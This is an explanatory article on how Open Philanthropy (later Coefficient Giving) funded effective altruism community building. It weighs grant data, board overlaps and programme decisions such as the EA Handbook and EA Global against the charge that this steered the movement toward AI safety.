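# Open Philanthropy's funding of effective altruism community building and the charge that it steered the movement toward AI safety

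## What Open Philanthropy funded and what its critics allege

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Its members divide their money and work among several problems, called cause areas. The main ones are global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are threats that could harm people worldwide, chiefly advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The movement also funds its own community building, which is work to recruit, inform and connect people.

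Starting in 2016, Open Philanthropy, which directs most of the giving of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the largest funder of effective altruism community building. Most of its community-building money came from a programme whose stated aim was to recruit people to work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Critics say this steered the movement toward AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Defenders answer that the funder stated its aim openly, and that arguments persuaded many people in the movement to adopt the same priorities.

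The organisations at issue have broad purposes, at least by name and origin. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) publishes the introductory EA Handbook and runs the EA Forum and EA Global, its main conference series for people already engaged with the movement. It also supports local and student groups, which hold discussions and introductory courses and are often a newcomer's first contact with the ideas. In its fundraising appeal for 2017, CEA gave its mission as building a global community of people who use evidence and scientific reasoning to work out how best to help others. 80,000 Hours, a charity named after the length of a working life, gives career advice. Introducing an episode of its podcast, Wiblin (2018) said the show was about the world's most pressing problems and how to use a career to solve them. The charity now concentrates on advanced AI.

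### The programme and its names

Open Philanthropy came to value effective altruism and to take AI risk seriously at about the same time. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had long put little weight on the views of people in one part of the movement, whom he had not met through GiveWell, the charity evaluator he also co-founded. He had thought they were too ready to draw very unusual conclusions from simple logic, and their preoccupation with AI had seemed strange to him. By 2016 he thought they had recognized an important problem early. He now regarded the EA community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", and he wrote that his changes of mind had helped cause one another. Part of the movement therefore cared about AI before the large grants began, and it helped persuade its future funder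 to take the risk seriously.

Nick Beckstead, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, led the first grants. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $1 million for Founders Pledge, which raises donations from entrepreneurs, and $1.4 million for SPARC and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teach reasoning skills. He also declared effective altruism a focus area. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $2.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant largely by charitable giving. People had pledged about $1.4 billion through Giving What We Can, then a CEA project, and Open Philanthropy estimated that these pledges would eventually bring effective charities at least $150 million they would not otherwise have received. It also cited the talent CEA had drawn into the movement, but did not cite AI or the long-term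 future as a reason for the grant. Beckstead investigated the grant while sitting on CEA's board of trustees, as CEA disclosed in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).

Claire Zabel writes in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that she took over from Beckstead in early 2019. Beckstead had done the job part-time, but by 2022 the team consisted of Zabel and three colleagues. By then the programme was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

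In February 2022, Zachary Robinson's *New grantmaking program* (2022) announced a second programme, for EA projects that help people and animals alive today. Open Philanthropy explained that its existing programme judged grants "through the lens of longtermism" and so passed over projects that were good by other standards. The new programme would have at least $10 million in its first year, none of it from longtermist funding. It began work that July, when Robinson's *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* (2022) named James Snowden to run it.

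This global health and wellbeing programme has mostly not competed for recruits. Basnak and Snowden (2025), in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program*, reported $28 million in commitments by March 2025, with about 71% going to groups that raise donations for charities and only 13% to groups that help people with their careers. They explained that global health work is shorter of money than of people, while the reverse is true of work on catastrophic risks. That split is reasonable, but it left the longtermist programme with even less of a counterweight in recruitment than the two budgets would suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), the smaller programme has nearly three times as much money available for 2026 as it had in earlier years.

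In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist programme Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. According to its web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the programme now aimed to increase the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes, "with a special focus on biosecurity and risks from advanced AI". Tom Barnes, in his *Quick takes* (2023), noticed similar changes at other EA organisations and guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations, but Zabel replied that for her it mostly was not. She had drafted the argument for such a shift in the summer of 2022, and she thought that people doing outreach were often "actually focused on GCRs or AI risk" while describing their work in other terms. A growing belief that powerful AI might arrive soon had strengthened her preference for the newer term. She fairly answers the suspicion of spin, but she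 also concedes that some outreach under broader names had a narrower aim.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It now supports the EA movement through its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which is separate from its funds for AI and biosecurity.

### The purpose and the mistakes, in Zabel's account

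Zabel explained the purpose of the longtermist programme most clearly in her 2022 update. Her team tried to enlarge and support the pool of people who were motivated and in a position to work on longtermist problems, rather than make progress on those problems directly. One such problem is existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

She thought the grants had high expected value because funding was plentiful but suitable people were scarce. In her experience, most longtermist projects were held back by "the dearth of aligned people who are good fits", meaning capable people who shared the goals. The number of grantmakers limited how much money could be spent. Her team also had a long list of possible projects that it could start sooner with more staff.

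She concluded from this that it was worth spending money to save committed people's time. Zabel compared career advice from 80,000 Hours with her team's own scholarships. Advice takes a moderate amount of money and many hours of an adviser's time for each person who changes career, while a scholarship costs much more but takes none of an adviser's time. She judged that scholarships achieved less per dollar but were often still worth funding, because advisers' time was scarcer than money. For the same reason, her team put less effort into deciding whether to renew existing grants and more into designing new programs that people could apply to.

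Her confidence in the older grants came partly from the team's own research. Enough people in promising longtermist work had reported, sometimes unprompted, that the funded projects significantly helped them get there. This is evidence that the grants achieved the programme's aim. It leaves out anyone the same conferences or student groups had helped into malaria control or animal welfare, because it measures only recruitment into longtermist work.

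The mistakes she listed were mostly about moving too slowly. She thought she should have hired more people, sooner, and with a slightly lower bar. She had also taken too long to prioritise time over cost, asked grantees for too much information, and not pushed hard enough for promising bets with little evidence behind them. She also tended to take on too many projects at once. She feared that her team would chase impressive numbers and prestigious names, and that she was shying away from the most pessimistic arguments about AI. She did not list harm to other causes as a mistake or a worry, which is unsurprising given her team's longtermist budget and brief. She did worry that many newer members would adopt the movement's beliefs without being able to evaluate or criticise them, which is close to what critics say.

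AI safety had a smaller place in these plans than the charge might suggest. Recruitment specifically for AI safety research was one of five kinds of project on which Zabel could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more. The others were books, videos and other material on EA and longtermism; training in careful reasoning; outreach beyond the English-speaking West; and advertising for existing content. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal explained that their team had later replaced its general 2021 call for outreach projects with two, one for AI alone and one for global catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics.

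### Longtermist, GCR and AI safety spending

Writers on both sides often use "longtermism", "global catastrophic risks" and "AI safety" as names for the same funding. Longtermism is a reason for acting, global catastrophic risks are a set of dangers, and AI safety is work on one of those dangers. A person can accept any of them without the others. Someone who works on pandemics may be a longtermist with no interest in AI. One person who replied to Barnes works on technical AI safety but is not a longtermist, and considers a disaster that might kill most people now alive reason enough to do the work. Barnes objected that the new vocabulary leaves out things longtermists care about. They think a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of humanity and is followed by recovery, and some of their projects, such as reforming institutions, do not concern catastrophes.

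Counting all of a general grant to CEA from the longtermist programme would overstate spending on AI safety, because the grant also pays for conferences and groups where people discuss poverty and animals. Counting only this programme would understate it, because Open Philanthropy paid for some AI recruitment elsewhere. *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, records $2.8 million under AI risk for the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to help newcomers start working in the field. Karnofsky likewise filed the 2016 grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two early centres of concern about AI, under AI risk, though he mentioned them in his passage on effective altruism. The AI budget is also far larger now. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*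 puts Good Ventures' expected AI grants for 2026 at about $1 billion. Most of that money is unrelated to effective altruism groups.

The labels on the grants also changed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy placed its CEA grant under growing and empowering "the effective altruism (EA) community". Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, June 2023)* (2023), which covers an $11 million grant to CEA, uses nearly the same phrase, but the community is now one of "people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The new wording is evidence that the funder came to describe its purpose differently, but the category attached to an old grant is not, because Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* later carried the heading Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building too. Sorting the grants by their present categories would therefore suggest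 a focus on catastrophic risk in 2017 that the original case for the grant did not express.

### What the charge consists of

The funding has drawn complaints from outside the movement and from within it. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) alleges that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists, a complaint that applies to community building for any cause. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* is closer to the charge that Open Philanthropy steered the movement toward AI safety. It argues that selection, incentives and community-building methods increasingly explain the considerable agreement within the movement better than open inquiry does. Open Philanthropy staff members Basnak and Snowden acknowledged part of the discontent, writing that the community had continued to shift its attention toward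 global catastrophic risks and that some members who work on global health felt undervalued.

The charge that Open Philanthropy steered the movement combines four claims. Each could be true even if the next is false, and they need different evidence.

1. Most community-building money came from a funder that wanted longtermist recruits. Grant records can settle this, so long as they also follow regranting, in which one organisation passes on a funder's money and chooses the recipients itself.
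2. Grantees changed what they did because of the money. Dates and stated reasons matter here: a syllabus, an admissions rule or a hiring plan that shifted after a grant, and some sign that the staff would have chosen otherwise. Without such a sign, a charity that followed its funder looks the same as one whose leaders already agreed with it.
3. Those changes affected who joined, who stayed and what work they chose. Surveys and career histories bear on this, but AI itself is a rival explanation. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that AI had advanced much faster than most people expected and that AI safety had become a field with its own momentum, whose student groups were often displacing EA groups. Some of that would have happened under any funder.
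4. The result was wrong. This might mean that other causes lost people or money they would otherwise have had, which requires an estimate of how the movement would have grown without the grants. Or it might mean that organisations presented work for one cause as effective altruism as a whole, which would be a fault even if no other cause lost anything. Barnes put the principle simply: it is probably bad to sell people on something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and do not tell them so. On this point the funder has a good defence of its own conduct. Eli Rose, in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (2022), recalled that about a year earlier his colleagues had publicly asked for projects that looked good "on a longtermist worldview". Zabel also noted in her update that the team sometimes backed a project for motives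 different from those of the people running it. But applicants for grants and readers of the EA Forum were the likely audience for such statements. A student who signed up for an introductory course would have had to learn of the aim from the group that ran it.

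## Grant records: who paid for community building

Most of the money came from a funder that wanted longtermist recruits, though the exact share depends on what one counts. The movement keeps no central accounts, so outsiders have had to estimate the totals from grant databases and donors' reports. Agarwalla (2023), in *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post*, traced about $290 million given between 2012 and June 2023. Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme supplied roughly 55% of this, with about $147 million given directly and about $12 million through the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to community projects. Adding Open Philanthropy's other grants, and early gifts from Good Ventures to GiveWell, raises the share to 63%.

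Agarwalla had first published a smaller total, $245 million, with the longtermist programme's share at almost 65%. The share fell by ten points because private donors and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, supplied new records, and because Agarwalla began to count part of the budgets of organisations that helped the movement grow but do not exist mainly to build it. These were GiveWell, some animal charities and longtermist research institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute. How much of each budget to count is a matter of judgement. Agarwalla put the true total at $300–350 million and regretted giving exact figures instead of ranges. If the total is $350 million and none of the missing money came from the longtermist programme, the programme's share is about 45%.

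The share is higher when calculated from Zabel's figures. She reported how much her team had committed in each of three years, and the amounts are nearly twice those in the dataset.

| Year | Longtermist programme, from Zabel | Longtermist programme, from Agarwalla | All funders, from Agarwalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17M | $8.8M | $17.0M |
| 2020 | $26M | $13.8M | $19.9M |
| 2021 | $60M | $33.8M | $51.1M |

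In each year, Zabel's figure for one programme matches or exceeds the dataset's figure for all funders combined. Zabel reported commitments, which can include money promised for later years, and counted everything her team supported. Agarwalla counted only movement-building grants that outsiders could trace, and discounted those to research institutes. These differences probably explain the gap, but neither has reconciled the figures. Using Zabel's totals for those three years would raise the programme's share to about 61%, though some of the extra money may have gone to projects that Agarwalla would not call movement building.

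In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, gave $43 million of the $141 million in the dataset, compared with $62 million from Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme. FTX collapsed that November, and many grantees left the money unspent in case they had to return it. The fund was the only other donor to support community building on this scale, and it also wanted longtermist recruits. Without Open Philanthropy, the movement would have had much less money, but its funding might still have favoured longtermism.

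### Regranting and shared staff

A student group could depend on Open Philanthropy's money without applying to it for a grant. Until May 2021, CEA paid for most of the part-time and full-time work on EA groups, and most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme. CEA then narrowed its support to selected groups, and the EA Infrastructure Fund began to pay for others. In 2022, that fund got about 83% of its money from the longtermist programme. The same year, Open Philanthropy took over most of the funding of university groups, from CEA in April and from the Infrastructure Fund in August. A university organiser might have had three different funders within two years, with nearly all the money coming from Open Philanthropy.

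Some of the money passed through several organisations before reaching its recipients. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.8 million for EA Funds, which housed the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant went to CEA, which passed it to the two funds, whose managers chose the recipients. Anyone who counted only the final grantmaker would have found a fairly varied set of funders. Open Philanthropy described the purpose as increasing the impact of "effective altruist projects", but filed the grant under its work to enlarge the community of people trying to improve the long-run future. CEA declined to disclose how much it spent on its main grants to groups in 2019, 2021 and 2022, so the dataset relies on estimates for those years.

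Several people also held positions at both Open Philanthropy and the organisations it funded. Beckstead joined CEA's UK board in 2014, two years before he began to lead Open Philanthropy's grants to the movement. When CEA launched EA Funds in 2017, he ran its community and long-term future funds, until July 2018. CEA said it had chosen grantmakers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell because they were good evaluators and knew best which gaps Open Philanthropy had left. Zabel joined the UK board in 2019, the year she took over the grant programme. In 2023 her colleague Eli Rose joined the US board of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity. Zachary Robinson, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, was already US chief executive of Effective Ventures and later became head of CEA.

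Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in March 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's longtermist team a month later. Max Daniel, chair of the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Most managers of the two funds worked at organisations that got more than 70% of their budgets from Open Philanthropy.

The overlap between funder and board makes it hard to treat the Infrastructure Fund as an independent judge of which community projects deserved money. It does not prove that anyone gave orders, and in a movement this small, a charity that wants well-informed board members will often find them at its funder. The organisations seem to have seen the problem. According to an overview on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy were trying to become more independent of each other after the funding upheavals of 2023.

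### How CEARCH divided the money by cause

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies causes and advises donors, later made a broader count for a group of donors who wanted to know what others were neglecting. It covered all "meta" work, which helps other people do good: community building, career support, fundraising for charities, and research into which causes and charities are best. CEARCH found $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023, or $419 million in all. It left out FTX, whose grants had come to resemble loans because recipients might have to return them. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of that, about 71%. With FTX left out of both counts, CEARCH's totals for 2021 and 2022 are about twice Agarwalla's, but Open Philanthropy provided well over half of the money in each.

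CEARCH attributed $274 million to longtermism, $67 million to global health, $53 million to work across causes and $25 million to animal welfare. The gap between longtermism and global health is proportionally wider when research into priorities is excluded. About $51 million of the global health money paid for such research, which leaves $16 million for careers, fundraising and community building, compared with about $259 million for longtermism. CEARCH warned that it had probably overstated research spending, partly because it counted nearly all grantmakers as research bodies even when they also raised money for charities. Correcting for this would narrow the gap but not close it, because global health received only $67 million in total.

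The split is a poor guide to what the money bought. The largest item in the longtermist total is $153 million for "other" work, which covers national and local EA organisations, events, student outreach and books. Many of these serve several causes at once, and CEARCH published its totals without a rule for classifying them. CEARCH reported that most of Open Philanthropy's meta money went to longtermism, while EA Funds, Giving What We Can and some other smaller funders prioritised cross-cause work, so it may have classified some general EA organisations by who funded them. Moving the whole $153 million to the cross-cause column would cut longtermism's share from 65% to 29% and raise the cross-cause share to 49%. That would overcorrect, because some of the "other" money surely paid for groups and events devoted to AI or pandemics. The true figure is somewhere in between, and finding it would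 require the grantees' own budgets.

Across Open Philanthropy's total giving, by contrast, global health received more than any other cause. Open Philanthropy gave about $606 million in 2022, roughly ten times what the dataset records for the longtermist programme that year. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the funder raised this to $1 billion in July, about as much as Good Ventures expected to spend on AI that year.

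Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, at first thought that AI and other longtermist work was squeezing global health, but then added more funders and found that GiveWell was maintaining its grants. The public database may omit as much as half of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants for 2025, which would make global health's share look too large. In any case, the size of the global health budget does not rebut a charge about recruitment, because Open Philanthropy spent most of its money for direct aid on global health and most of its money for recruiting new people on a different cause.

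### The incentives this created

A critic on the EA Forum wrote that the longtermist programme supplied 80% of CEA's budget in 2023, which the critic thought gave CEA an obvious incentive to favour whatever the programme favoured. The critic compared CEA to a hypothetical Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The centre hires many cardiologists, steers students toward cardiology and devotes a whole instance of its flagship conference to the subject, much as CEA devoted one EA Global in 2024 to catastrophic risks. The critic accepted that a centre may do all of this, but objected to its name, which implies a balanced view of medicine, and to any suggestion that it speaks for the whole profession.

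The analogy is a good argument against misleading names but weaker as proof of distortion, because effective altruists are expected to judge which cause matters most, whereas doctors don't have to decide which organ matters most. An EA organisation could honestly conclude that one cause deserves most of its effort, but CEA might have trouble reaching any other conclusion while one programme provided most of its funding.

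Another participant in the discussion described how the imbalance might reinforce itself. Organisations that depend on catastrophic-risk money give more attention to catastrophic risks. The community then becomes more focused on them, because members defer to these organisations and people with other priorities gradually leave. Funders of global health and animal welfare decide that supporting this narrower community would do little for their causes, so they don't fund it. The organisations then depend even more on catastrophic-risk money.

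At least one of the largest donors to 80,000 Hours from 2014 to 2018 later stopped considering it for donations, partly because he disagreed with the priority it gave AI. The dataset gives less support to the idea that many donors left. Giving by "other donors", mostly individuals and small foundations, rose from $1.4 million in 2017 to $5.9 million in 2022. Their share of funding fell from 18% to 4% because giving by the big funders grew much faster. Some of these smaller donors were also longtermists, so the figures cannot rule out that donors with other priorities were driven away. But Open Philanthropy seems to have outspent the smaller donors more than it drove them away.

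Another, simpler explanation for the missing global health money is that recruiting people in rich countries is expensive, and a donor who can buy malaria nets needs a strong reason to pay for a student conference instead. Open Philanthropy's own global health and wellbeing programme seems to have reasoned this way when it favoured groups that raise donations. The critic conceded that this might be sound judgement about costs, but replied that it did not change CEA's incentives. A funder that valued effective altruism for its own sake could pay for conferences and a website open to every cause without asking which cause would gain most. The critic is right about incentives, but the reply also means that any fault lies partly with the donors who valued a broad movement and did not pay for it.

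Staff at the grantees described funders influencing their work without giving instructions. The person who ran the EA Forum for CEA wrote that nobody at Open Philanthropy had made maximising career changes a condition of funding, and could not recall anyone there asking for changes to the site. But funding proposals included data on how the Forum affected people's careers, because Open Philanthropy cared about that. A former organiser at EA Germany, who held a CEA grant for two years, felt unable to justify work whose results were hard to trace, such as mentoring, a shared workspace or closed events for committed members. This is some evidence that the money changed what grantees did, though the organiser described pressure to produce measurable results, which need not have involved AI.

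Some members also complained that Open Philanthropy had great power over the movement but accepted little responsibility for it. They said the funder treated each grant as a transaction that had to bring in recruits or other resources, while many members thought they had joined a community whose people would look after one another. A reply from the funder's side, apparently by Moskovitz, described the movement as a varied group that shares the question of how to do the most good, not an answer, and that often seemed alien to the writer's values. The writer thought it was hard, in theory and practice, to make Open Philanthropy accountable to such a group, or the reverse. The funder could not keep Bankman-Fried off podcasts, for example, though it could withhold money afterward, which would badly damage its reputation in the community.

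That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Open Philanthropy for everything effective altruists do. But Open Philanthropy could have ended most of CEA's income with one decision, and no group of members had comparable power over Open Philanthropy.

### Attempts to find other donors

In *Stewardship* (2025), CEA's chief executive, Zach, and his chief of staff, Oscar, were grateful to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures but warned that depending on them was dangerous because "single points of failure pose huge risks". They admitted that CEA, like many EA organisations, had never learned to raise money because it could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. CEA's spending grew from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, and it cut costs by about a quarter in 2024.

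The risk had already affected groups further down the funding chain. After FTX collapsed, EA Berlin, which had hundreds of engaged members, held a hiring round for a paid organiser and then cancelled the post because CEA would not fund it. CEA said it had never guaranteed the money and that it preferred to start something in a new country.

The results so far are modest for community building. Zach and Oscar (2026), in *Building sustainable momentum*, reported that CEA spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025, but not how much of that came from Coefficient Giving, so the 80% figure for 2023 is still the best guide to CEA's dependence. The catastrophic-risk programme also continued to pay for general work, including a £240,000 grant to the CEA team that supports local and student groups (Longterm Wiki, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)*).

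CEA merged with EA Funds in July 2025, partly to widen the movement's sources of money. The Animal Welfare Fund then raised $9.9 million in one year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community building, operated at a low level while CEA looked for someone to lead it. Until that fund raises more money of its own, the main effect of the merger is to put the movement's largest community organisation and one of its few alternative funders under the same management.

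Funding has diversified more in charitable giving than in community building. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, estimated that donors moved about $1.2 billion through the effective giving network in 2024, with Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund accounting for much of the diversification. Coefficient Giving is still the largest single funder of charities that work one step removed from direct help, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Its own sources of money have begun to diversify too. It reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion that year, over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. For grantees this is a smaller change than it sounds, because the same staff still advise on where much of the money goes.

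The largest new source of funding may be people who got rich at AI companies. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (December 2025), jenn noted that Anthropic might soon go public and that many AI workers were familiar with effective altruism and planned to donate. Jenn worried less about which causes they would choose than about how sudden wealth affects a community built on trust. In 2022, when FTX money was plentiful, members had complained that applicants were feigning interest in the movement to get grants, but FTX's collapse cut that discussion short.

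One reader who replied to jenn saw a conflict of interest, because donors who still own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to dislike campaigns to pause AI development, and charities that hope for their money may avoid the subject without being asked. The reader proposed that organisations disclose how much they receive from such donors, that many of them limit the proportion of their funding that comes from these donors, and that those working on AI policy refuse large gifts from them. Another reader doubted that the movement would receive much of the money, because most billionaires set up their own foundations and choose charities themselves.

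These donors may have wider interests than their employment suggests. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* describes some who pledged a tenth of their income as students and others who have given through GiveWell for years. It also says, though, that nobody knows when the money will arrive or how they will spend it. Some are already working with Coefficient Giving to spread their donations across animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Their money would make CEA less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but CEA would still be applying to the same organisation if the money came through Coefficient Giving.

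## Programme decisions: the handbook, conferences and student groups

CEA's dependence on one programme would matter less if its staff would have made the same decisions with another funder's money. That can't be tested directly, but CEA and Open Philanthropy gave public reasons for several of the decisions, and members of the movement disputed them. It is therefore possible to judge in those cases whether funding or staff conviction explains more.

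### The handbook and the 70–80% target

In 2018 CEA released a second edition of the EA Handbook. One reader counted the pages and found that AI filled 45.7% of the sections on causes. In the articles on animals and global poverty, more than half the text of each was reasons not to choose that cause. The reader thought any newcomer would conclude that the movement had agreed on AI as its top priority.

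CEA conceded that the handbook "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but gave the views of some CEA staff, and that it should have changed either the contents or the way it presented them. It later added a note saying that CEA had chosen the material and that others in the movement might disagree.

On that account, the staff's own views explain the second edition better than funding does. Open Philanthropy had justified its large grant to CEA the year before mainly by the donations CEA would bring to charities, and nothing in its published case for the grant gave CEA a reason to write a book about AI. An organisation might prefer to blame its employees' opinions rather than its donor's wishes, but it was also unflattering for CEA to admit that it had presented those opinions as the movement's.

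The third edition drew the same complaint. In 2022 a critic alleged that CEA had sought little or no advice from outside longtermism. The critic relied on what CEA staff had reportedly told another member about the introductory course on which the handbook was based. Max Dalton, who ran CEA at the time, remembered otherwise. Aaron Gertler, who had turned the course into the handbook, said he had exchanged emails with two people from the global development and animal welfare communities, written to several more who did not reply, and given the draft to a dozen test readers.

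Gertler classed three sections as near-term in focus, four as longtermist and one as neutral. The critic disputed that three were near-term, because much of the required reading in those sections was about general ideas such as triage and moral progress. The required reading on longtermism, existential risk and emerging technologies was all about longtermist causes. Gertler had already acknowledged that the handbook covered those subjects in more detail, though he thought the imbalance was minor compared with the second edition's. The critic was right about the required reading, because an essay on triage gives a newcomer no more reason to work on malaria than on AI.

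Where CEA had to divide content between causes, Dalton wanted it to represent the range of expert views on which causes matter most, rather than split it evenly. His best guess was that perhaps 70–80% of expert opinion favoured longtermist or existential-risk work, and he said CEA was aiming to give that work roughly the same share of content. He admitted that the data were weak. He had tried a couple of times to commission a survey of everyone who had spent more than a year thinking open-mindedly about the question, but had not succeeded.

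Several members replied that such a survey would mostly measure who becomes an expert. One, a committed longtermist, said that people who spend years comparing causes tend to be those who think the answer is far from obvious and are drawn to esoteric causes. The survey would under-represent people who heard about effective altruism in 2013 and immediately set out to earn money for poverty charities. Another critic noted that most jobs in comparing causes had been at institutes with a longtermist outlook. A third said that treating each employee of such an institute as a separate expert was double counting. If the Future of Humanity Institute hired a hundred more people who shared its views, poll results would shift even though nobody had learned anything.

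The same member argued that people who disagree with the prevailing answer tend to leave rather than object. They can work on global development or animal welfare outside the movement, while longtermists have fewer alternatives. The remaining experts would then lean further toward longtermism each year.

Dalton agreed that selection was a serious problem and that CEA could not avoid it by deferring to others, because someone must always choose the experts or the method. He still preferred deferring to experts over relying on his staff's best guess, since most of them had not studied all the arguments closely. His choice between two poor methods was sensible, but deferring to experts cannot support a figure as definite as 70–80%. It also gave Open Philanthropy a possible indirect influence on the handbook, even if the funder never mentioned it, because Open Philanthropy had funded the Future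 of Humanity Institute since 2016 and so was paying some of the experts whose views CEA hoped to reflect.

Another member had not seen the 70–80% figure before and asked CEA to publish its shares for other causes, with reasons. At the time, the first sentence of CEA's strategy page listed global poverty, factory farming and existential risk side by side. In a long review of CEA's community building, also from 2022, an anonymous reviewer found more broadly that CEA had rarely published evaluations of its programmes, even after promising them, and that problems had lasted longer as a result. CEA staff commented on drafts, and CEA added some of the reviewer's concerns to its public list of mistakes. The reviewer also believed that Dalton put accountability to CEA's board and funders ahead of accountability to the community. The board and funders overlapped because Open Philanthropy staff sat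 on the board.

The introductory course still had much the same structure two years later. *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) reports that the first three weeks used global health and animal welfare to illustrate general ideas. The next three covered longtermism, AI risk and the thesis that this may be the most important century in history.

### EA Global before 2024

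Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, argued in 2018 that the handbook was part of a pattern. He counted 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at that year's EA Global, against 4.5 on animals and 3 on global poverty. He wrote that many of the people he considered leaders in EA poverty work had stopped attending, and that he himself went only every other time. He expected the pattern to reinforce itself, because a later survey of attendees would show that they favoured existential risk. He suggested that anything branded as representing effective altruism might have to devote at least 20% of its content to each main cause.

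The CEA employee who chose the speakers classified the same talks very differently, counting 25% as about AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% as about animals, 14% as about global health and development, and the rest as about policy, rationality and other topics. About 25 outside advisers helped choose speakers, but CEA did not publish their names when members asked.

CEA's own figures show a shift after that. Robinson reported that a third of the content on the three main stages in 2023 dealt with questions common to all causes. Of the remainder, 64% concerned existential risk, 21% global health and 15% animal welfare, or about 43%, 14% and 10% of all content on those stages. Existential risk's share had grown a great deal since 2018, global health's had stayed level, and animal welfare's had fallen by about half. The comparison is rough, since the 2018 count covered all talks and had separate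 categories for policy and "other". The 2023 split appears to be the latest CEA has published. The existential risk share was below Dalton's 70–80%, but animal welfare would also have failed Savoie's test.

### The 2024 conference on catastrophic risks

CEA then announced that its February 2024 EA Global conference in the Bay Area would be devoted to AI and other global catastrophic risks, along with policy and community building that might help reduce them. People working on other causes could still apply on equal terms, but CEA expected them to find the event less useful.

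In the announcement, CEA said that most of its funding came from donors who prioritised catastrophic risks, chiefly Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme, and that these donors were "more excited" about CEA trying events on their subject than on others. CEA had attracted little money from donors focused on animals or global health. It pointed out that the catastrophic-risk money also paid for programmes that served every cause, so members who cared about poverty benefited from a funder with other priorities.

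CEA gave two further reasons. Most of its events team leaned toward catastrophic risks, and some particularly wanted to work on events about them, though most were also keen on conferences for other causes. The team had explored one on global health and, in less depth, one on farmed animals. The Bay Area event had also long attracted people interested in AI safety, and attendees from other fields had complained that they found few colleagues there, so a more accurate description would at least tell them what to expect.

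The head of another community-building organisation called the decision corrosive to a "big tent" movement and thought CEA should leave such events to sister organisations. A second commenter objected mainly to the name EA Global, because it implied that the conference represented the whole movement. CEA had already defended the name in its announcement, saying that a new brand would take effort it did not want to put into an experiment, and that it doubted a "GCRs Global" would attract many people who would not otherwise come to an EA Global. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go further, describing EA Global as three or four barely related conferences in one building and saying that conversations with people from other causes often ended soon after each side had named its field.

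Another commenter asked what CEA would do with two or three times the budget. A member of the events team said the first priority would probably be travel grants. The team would also push harder for a smaller general conference in the Bay Area, but the staff member doubted that more money would much change the balance between general and single-cause events at that stage. This supports the view that conviction mattered as well as funding, although more money from the same donors might not have the same effect as money from donors with other preferences.

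The event went fairly well for those who came. EA Global (2024) reported 820 attendees, of whom 184 answered the feedback survey. Some 37% rated it more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about the same and 9% less valuable, and the other 20% had never been to one. Respondents were slightly more willing to recommend it than the previous year's Bay Area event, but they made fewer new connections. Some thought it focused too much on AI at the expense of other catastrophic risks. About 90% said they would probably have attended a general conference anyway. CEA acknowledged that it might have lost experienced people from other fields, whom the attendee survey could not reach.

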